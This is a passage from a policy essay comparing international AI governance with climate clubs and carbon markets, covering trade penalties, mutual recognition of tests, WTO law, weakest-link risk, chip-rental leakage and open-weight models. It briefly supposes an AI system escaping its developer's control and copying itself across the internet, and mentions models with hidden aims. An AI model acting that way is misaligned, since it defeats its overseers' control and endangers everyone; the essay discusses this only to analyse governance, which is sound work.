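Most of the gain from joining comes from tariffs worth $36.7 billion that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, assuming they don't retaliate. Even without the gain from these tariffs, the United States would lose only $1.2 billion by joining, compared with $8.6 billion by staying out.

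Nordhaus then simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 3 per cent was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 per cent secured nearly all of them. At $100 the club achieved very little except at the highest tariffs, and some regions stayed out even at 10 per cent. Higher carbon prices discourage joining because they steeply raise the cost of cutting emissions without a similar rise in what the tariff costs an outsider.

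Certified AI states would face the same difficulty. A modest trade penalty might persuade a state to require safety tests that delay a model by a month, but would be much less likely to persuade it to give up frontier training.

Nordhaus's result seems to contradict Heitzig and Kornek, in whose model countries often formed a global coalition without any penalty by dividing the gains so that everyone wanted to join. Nordhaus rules out such payments, partly because he thinks they make coalitions unstable. For example, if three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Heitzig and Kornek avoid this by fixing in advance how partners share a surplus. Governments have no such rule, so penalties are probably the safer basis for an AI agreement, provided its members are large enough for the penalties to hurt.

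The kind of penalty matters too. Nordhaus found that tariffs based on the carbon in each product did little to persuade countries to join, because they miss most of what a country emits. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. A ban on AI imports would have the same weakness against a state whose developers sold mainly at home.

### Combining links with central rules

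Certification could also help pairs of jurisdictions recognise each other's tests and approvals. *A balance of bottom-up and top-down in linking climate policies* (Green, Sterner and Wagner, 2014) compares linking carbon markets without agreed targets to a monetary union in which every member can print money. The EU had this problem in the trial phase of its carbon market, from 2005 to 2007. Each government largely chose its own cap, and together they issued far too many allowances. The price fell sharply in April 2006, when traders realised this. The over-allocation eased only after the European Commission gained more power over the caps.

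Green, Sterner and Wagner therefore recommend building links gradually and judging them against common targets set through international negotiations. Governments should start with a few partners that have strong regulators, perhaps limit trade between them at first, and agree in advance what happens if one leaves. They should also avoid indirect links. If A accepts B's AI approvals and B accepts C's, a model from C could reach A without A having assessed C's regulator.

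Sterner and Wagner's *Linking in a world of significant policy uncertainty*, written after Ontario joined the California–Québec market, again calls for a balance of local and central action. Ontario soon left, which supports their earlier advice about exit terms.

Aviation already combines a common floor with recognition of foreign certificates. Trager and colleagues cite a Chinese law that recognises foreign flight-crew licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, so China does not have to negotiate a separate standard with every country. An IAIO standard could provide the same kind of floor for recognising foreign AI tests, and each government could still demand more for the models it considered most dangerous.

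The central body also has limits. Green, Sterner and Wagner warn that once a club has many members, its rules become almost as hard to negotiate as a global agreement. That is a reason to let a small group write the first standards, but states that join later may resent rules they had no part in writing.

### Whether trade law would allow it

Nordhaus accepts that his tariff conflicts with current trade law. He proposes amending the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Trager and colleagues think their narrower restrictions could comply with existing World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which allow measures necessary to protect life and health, as well as some security measures.

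To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much trade it restricts and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. A state that banned AI services from a country without a working regulator would have a fairly strong case, especially if the ban followed an agreed international standard. It would have a weak case for banning the pump from the earlier example, because it could test the pump instead.

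The security exception may offer less protection than Trager and colleagues suggest. Since 2019, WTO panels have examined for themselves whether a government really faced an emergency in international relations. In 2022, one panel rejected the United States' claim that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. But the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Fear of retaliation may therefore restrain governments more than fear of losing a WTO case.

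### What poorer states would need

A poor state could pass the right AI laws and still fail an audit because it had too few qualified inspectors. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO monitor companies for any state that asks, while the state keeps the power to punish them. ICAO already helps states that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training there.

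Climate clubs usually also make allowances for poorer countries. Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income per person. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would give developing countries with low emissions until 2055 to reach net zero and allow lower tariffs against them if they stayed out of the club. The largest emitters would get neither concession.

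For AI, the obligations could depend on how much computing power a country has. A state with no large data centre can't host frontier training, so it might need only a law against building one without a licence. Full obligations would begin before the first large data centre opened. A permanent exemption would be dangerous because developers could move to exempt countries.

Poorer states would also want a say in the standards. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for leading AI states, balanced by seats for others. Leading states would probably insist on their seats, but if they controlled the board, other governments might see certification as a way to protect American or Chinese companies from competition.

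### Military AI and states that refuse audits

The scheme leaves out AI that a government builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and military agreements to take longer. ICAO's founding convention also excludes military aircraft, but AI is harder to divide this way because a developer can supply the same model to an army and to the public. A government could also call a training run military to avoid the licensing rules. Certified states could at least require a civilian licence before anyone released a model that began as a military project.

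The two leading AI states would currently struggle to qualify, because the United States has no federal licensing system to audit and China's approvals largely concern content control. Both governments might also refuse an audit for fear of revealing secrets, even if the IAIO examined only their regulators. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear proliferation.

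Other states could start without them, but probably not with compulsory trade restrictions. If A in the earlier example never joined, B would gain $30 billion a year by joining the scheme and $40 billion by staying outside and trading with A. The smaller states could still agree on standards, audit one another and use the results to decide whose safety tests to accept. They could add the trade restrictions once a market as large as A's had joined.

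## Where catastrophic AI risk differs from carbon emissions

Carbon markets are a useful guide to AI only where the two problems are alike, and the most basic difference is in what is being regulated. One tonne of carbon dioxide is as harmful as any other, but two AI models trained with the same amount of computation can carry very different risks.

### Why units of AI risk are not interchangeable

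Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that it doesn't matter where countries reduce greenhouse gases, because only the total affects the climate. Trading allowances therefore leaves the harm unchanged.

Tradable permits for AI training would not have this property. Suppose states A and B each issue 10 permits, and each permit allows one large training run. A's developers guard their models well, so each of their runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. B's developers are careless, so each of theirs has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes from all 20 runs is 0.011. If B's developers buy all of A's permits, it rises to 0.020, even with the same number of runs. If A's developers buy all of B's, it falls to 0.002. Careless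 developers spend less on safeguards, so they can often afford to pay more for a permit.

Governments could require ten permits for each run in B. Climate rules already use exchange rates like this, and typically count a tonne of methane as nearly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scientists can base that rate on measurements of how much heat methane traps, but nobody can yet measure how much more dangerous a training run is in one country than in another.

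The United States already treats identical chips differently according to their use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because the Bureau considers them less of a security threat.

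Mistakes are also harder to correct in AI regulation than in a carbon market. When Ontario's exit left too many allowances in the market, California and Québec retired some of their own to compensate. If a regulator approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, it couldn't offset the harm by refusing the next one.

These differences matter most for compute caps and levies, which need a common unit. Governments can recognise each other's safety tests without assuming that all models are equally dangerous, but the tests then have to identify the dangerous models.

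### Total effort and the weakest participant

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to supply it. Economists usually assume that contributions to it add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the smallest contribution, and others on the largest. If three states contribute 3, 3 and 1 units of effort, the amount supplied is 7 when contributions add up, 1 when it depends on the smallest, and 3 when it depends on the largest.

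| What counts | Amount supplied | Example from Barrett |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | 7 | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| The weakest participant's effort | 1 | Eradicating a disease |
| The best effort | 3 | Discovering a vaccine |

Hirshleifer showed that free-riding is less of a problem when the weakest participant determines the result. When contributions add up, the three identical countries from the earlier sections supply 1 unit each, although the group would do best at 3 each. When only the smallest contribution counts, all three have to pay for every extra unit, so the group does best at 1 unit each. Each country will also choose 1 unit if it expects the others to. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As the theory predicted, people free-rode least when the smallest contribution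 counted and most when the largest did.

A country that cares less about the result can hold everyone back. If the third country gains only 0.2 from each unit instead of 1, it stops at 0.2, and the other two have no reason to do more. The group would do best at about 0.73 units each. If all three moved to that level, the other two would gain a combined 0.57 and the third would lose 0.14, so the two could pay it to keep up. They could also help lower its costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, found that reducing even one participant's costs benefits all of them.

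The campaign to eradicate smallpox worked partly this way. Foreign donors contributed about $100 million to help poor countries eliminate the disease, and the world has since saved about $1.35 billion a year. Even with returns this large, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money.

Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right way to supply a good that depends on the weakest participant, because states can refuse to join and a single refusal may defeat the effort. This complicates the common argument that a global danger from AI calls for a global treaty. If every state had to take part, the treaty would need a way to help or pressure the least willing states.

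### Which description fits AI

Harm from ordinary AI-enabled fraud mostly adds up across countries, so each state that reduces it lowers the world total. But a model that helps someone make a pandemic pathogen is closer to the weakest-participant case. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this category because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and copied itself across the internet would be similar.

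Safety research depends more on the single best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect a model's hidden aims, every developer can use it. Hirshleifer's theory predicts that countries will free-ride most on this kind of work. They may also have reasons to keep the results to themselves. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it could spread abilities with military uses.

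Even catastrophic risk depends on every participant, not only the weakest, since five careless states are more dangerous than one. If each state might cause a catastrophe by itself, the overall risk is the chance that at least one of them does.

### Five states with independent risks

Suppose five states each have a 1 per cent chance of causing an AI catastrophe in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent, so the total risk is 4.9 per cent. In general, if state *i* has a risk of *r*ᵢ, the total is

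1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)(1 − *r*₄)(1 − *r*₅).

All of these numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if four states, and then all five, adopt strict rules.

| | Risk in each of the four | Risk in the fifth | Total risk in a year | Total risk over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No strict rules | 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Four states adopt them | 0.1% | 1% | 1.4% | 13% |
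| Activity then moves to the fifth | 0.1% | 4% | 4.4% | 36% |
| All five adopt them | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

If no activity moves between states, the four states remove more than two-thirds of the total risk without the fifth, so rules can be useful without every country adopting them. The total of small independent risks is close to their sum, much as with emissions. But the fifth state then accounts for most of the remaining risk. If the other four eliminated the rest of their own risk, the total would fall only from 1.4 to 1 per cent, whereas bringing in the fifth would reduce it to 0.5 per cent.

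Leakage undoes most of the gain, but partial coverage still leaves the world slightly safer than before. It would make the world less safe only if the fifth state's risk rose above about 4.5 per cent.

AI leakage can be worse than carbon leakage because the activity may become more dangerous when it moves. Suppose a training run has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe without strict rules and a 1 in 10,000 chance with them. If runs that moved abroad still carried a 10 in 10,000 risk, strict rules would lower the total risk unless every run moved. If the risk abroad were 30 in 10,000, the rules would raise the total risk once more than about 31 per cent of runs moved.

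The assumption that the states' risks are independent also matters, because if all five relied on the same flawed safety method, their risks would rise together. Strict rules would not necessarily drive much activity to the fifth state, which might lack the chips, electricity or engineers to take it on.

### Leakage through rented chips

A steelmaker has to build or buy a plant abroad to escape a carbon price, but an AI developer may only have to rent computing power abroad to escape regulation. Chinese companies have rented foreign computing power on a large scale to get around American export controls.

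The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China. But as of August 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes how Singapore-based Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies.

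The November rule is meant to stop this through two licence requirements. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. They also need one for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

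Chinese companies began to react before the rule came out. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that several were trying to reserve foreign capacity because they expected tighter controls. The developer Moonshot has also reportedly looked for capacity in Europe, mainly to run finished models, but it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

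This is strong evidence that AI work can move to where the rules don't apply, but weaker evidence that safety rules would cause it to move. Chinese companies went abroad because they couldn't buy the chips at home. A developer that faced a month of safety tests would have less reason to move, especially if it still needed approval to sell its model in its main markets.

Chip smuggling also appears to limit the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. The prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that a substantial portion went to China. None of the defendants has been convicted. Even so, the controls do seem to make chips harder to get. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market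 price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has surged to $2.8 million.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in any country can copy them, and no government can recall the copies. These open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but they lag by only a short time. For each open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

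| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an average gap of about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in hacking skills, which matter more for catastrophic risk than general ability does. Raschka notes that closed developers may have had stronger models before they released them, so the full gap is probably larger.

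Suppose four states require developers to keep a dangerous capability behind safeguards, while a fifth lets a developer publish the weights of a model that has it. Within months, people in all five states can get the capability and remove the safeguards. In this case, protection depends on the state with the weakest rules. The other four would gain only a short time to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

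The permissive state could be a major AI power. China and the United States both host leading open-weight developers, and Mozilla reports that the US government recently debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. An agreement that left out either country would therefore have a large gap, even if every other country joined. Chip controls would only partly help. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, but a small group with a harmful purpose may need much less.

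### Whether rules can keep pace

Carbon regulators can set caps years ahead because a tonne of carbon dioxide will have much the same effect on the climate in 2035 as it does today. AI regulators don't have that stability, because the capabilities of AI models are changing quickly. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

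If the closed models' trend continued, the length of task these models can do would grow about 4.5 times during the year in which Guterres wants countries to develop a framework, and about 21 times during a two-year negotiation. If the best of them could do 12-hour tasks when the talks opened, their successors could do tasks of about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, when the talks closed. The trend could slow down, but negotiators can't count on that. Talks could also last longer than two years, since Switzerland and the EU needed almost ten to link their carbon markets.

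A single government can also be slow. The US House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access to chips in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. The Commerce Department shelved its own draft rules. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Department's enforcement staff then began reviewing how Chinese companies used chips abroad.

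The new rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the Department filed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The White House had to overcome the Department's resistance, and officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. Four months from Kimi K3 to a binding rule is quick for a government, but by then Moonshot had published the weights of a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

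Rules made quickly may not last, either. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide controls on AI chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and no one ever enforced it.

Neither route to common rules is clearly fast enough to keep up with the technology. Linked regimes can start with a few willing governments, but each has to update its own law when the technology changes. A global instrument could let an expert body update the rules for everyone, if governments were willing to give it that power. Under either route, a rule that prohibits a dangerous result, such as releasing a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, will probably stay useful longer than one based on a fixed amount of computation.

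### How far a few states could control the risk

The five-state example makes AI look harder to govern than it may be, because it spreads the risk evenly. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. If two leading states each had a yearly risk of 2.4 per cent and the other three had 0.05 per cent each, the total would again be 4.9 per cent.

| States that adopt strict rules | Total risk in a year |
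| --- | --- |
| None | 4.9% |
| The three smaller states, which cut their risk to zero | 4.7% |
| One leading state, which cuts its risk to 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Both leading states, which cut theirs to 0.1% | 0.3% |

An agreement between two governments would do far more than an agreement among the other three. Barrett gives a further reason to prefer small groups, which is that two members can each credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. In a large group, the others may do better by carrying on without the cheat, as the Kyoto Protocol's members did without the United States.

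Blomquist and colleagues suggest that leading states might supply some AI safety on their own, because they have the resources and would benefit enough to make it worthwhile. But they warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers could intensify a race. A leading state that sees the other as a military rival may refuse to restrain its own developers at all, which would leave the total at 2.6 per cent or more.

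The concentrated supply of chips gives governments another advantage. The Bureau can regulate data centres in countries that have signed no agreement, because they depend on American technology. Nvidia has also acted alone, imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on the cloud companies that rent out its chips. Carbon regulators have never had comparable leverage, because no single country or company controls the supply of fossil fuels.

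However, this power belongs mainly to the United States, which uses it for its own security. The licence requirement for the five named countries exempts American companies that meet certain reporting requirements, and it includes no test of whether anyone's models are safe. Other governments would have good reason to doubt that chip controls served a common safety standard unless American developers also had to meet it.

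### The value and danger of different rules

Different national rules can help governments find out what works. After a few years of incident reports to California and New York, for example, officials could compare the two sets of reports to see whether New York's shorter deadline brought useful warnings or mainly incomplete information. They couldn't make that comparison if both states had the same deadline.

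A global rule could also spread the same mistake everywhere. Suppose the five states in the first example are choosing a safety rule. Each candidate rule has an 80 per cent chance of cutting a state's yearly risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of doing nothing.

| | One common rule | Five different rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average total risk in the first year | 1.4% | 1.4% |
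| Chance that no state is protected | 20% | 0.03% |
| Chance that at least one state is unprotected | 20% | 67% |

Variety in rules helps the five states after the first year, because at least one rule almost certainly works and the other states can copy it. It does not make the first year any safer on average. If all five states adopt the same bad rule, they have no better example to follow and may also find the rule hard to change. Barrett notes that a standard, such as the QWERTY keyboard, can persist even when everyone would gain from replacing it.

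States can learn from each other's differing rules only if they can tell which ones work. A state with a useless rule and a 1 per cent yearly risk has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years, so its record will probably look as good as everyone else's. Governments would have to judge the rules by near misses, minor incidents and unannounced tests, and share the results.

Variety also makes leakage more likely. With five different rules, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one state is unprotected, and a weak rule may also be the cheapest for developers to follow. If developers move to a state with a weak rule, the other states could lose most of the benefit of their better rules before anyone has learned much. It would be safer for governments to agree on minimum results, such as preventing the release of certain dangerous capabilities, and experiment with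 different ways of achieving them.
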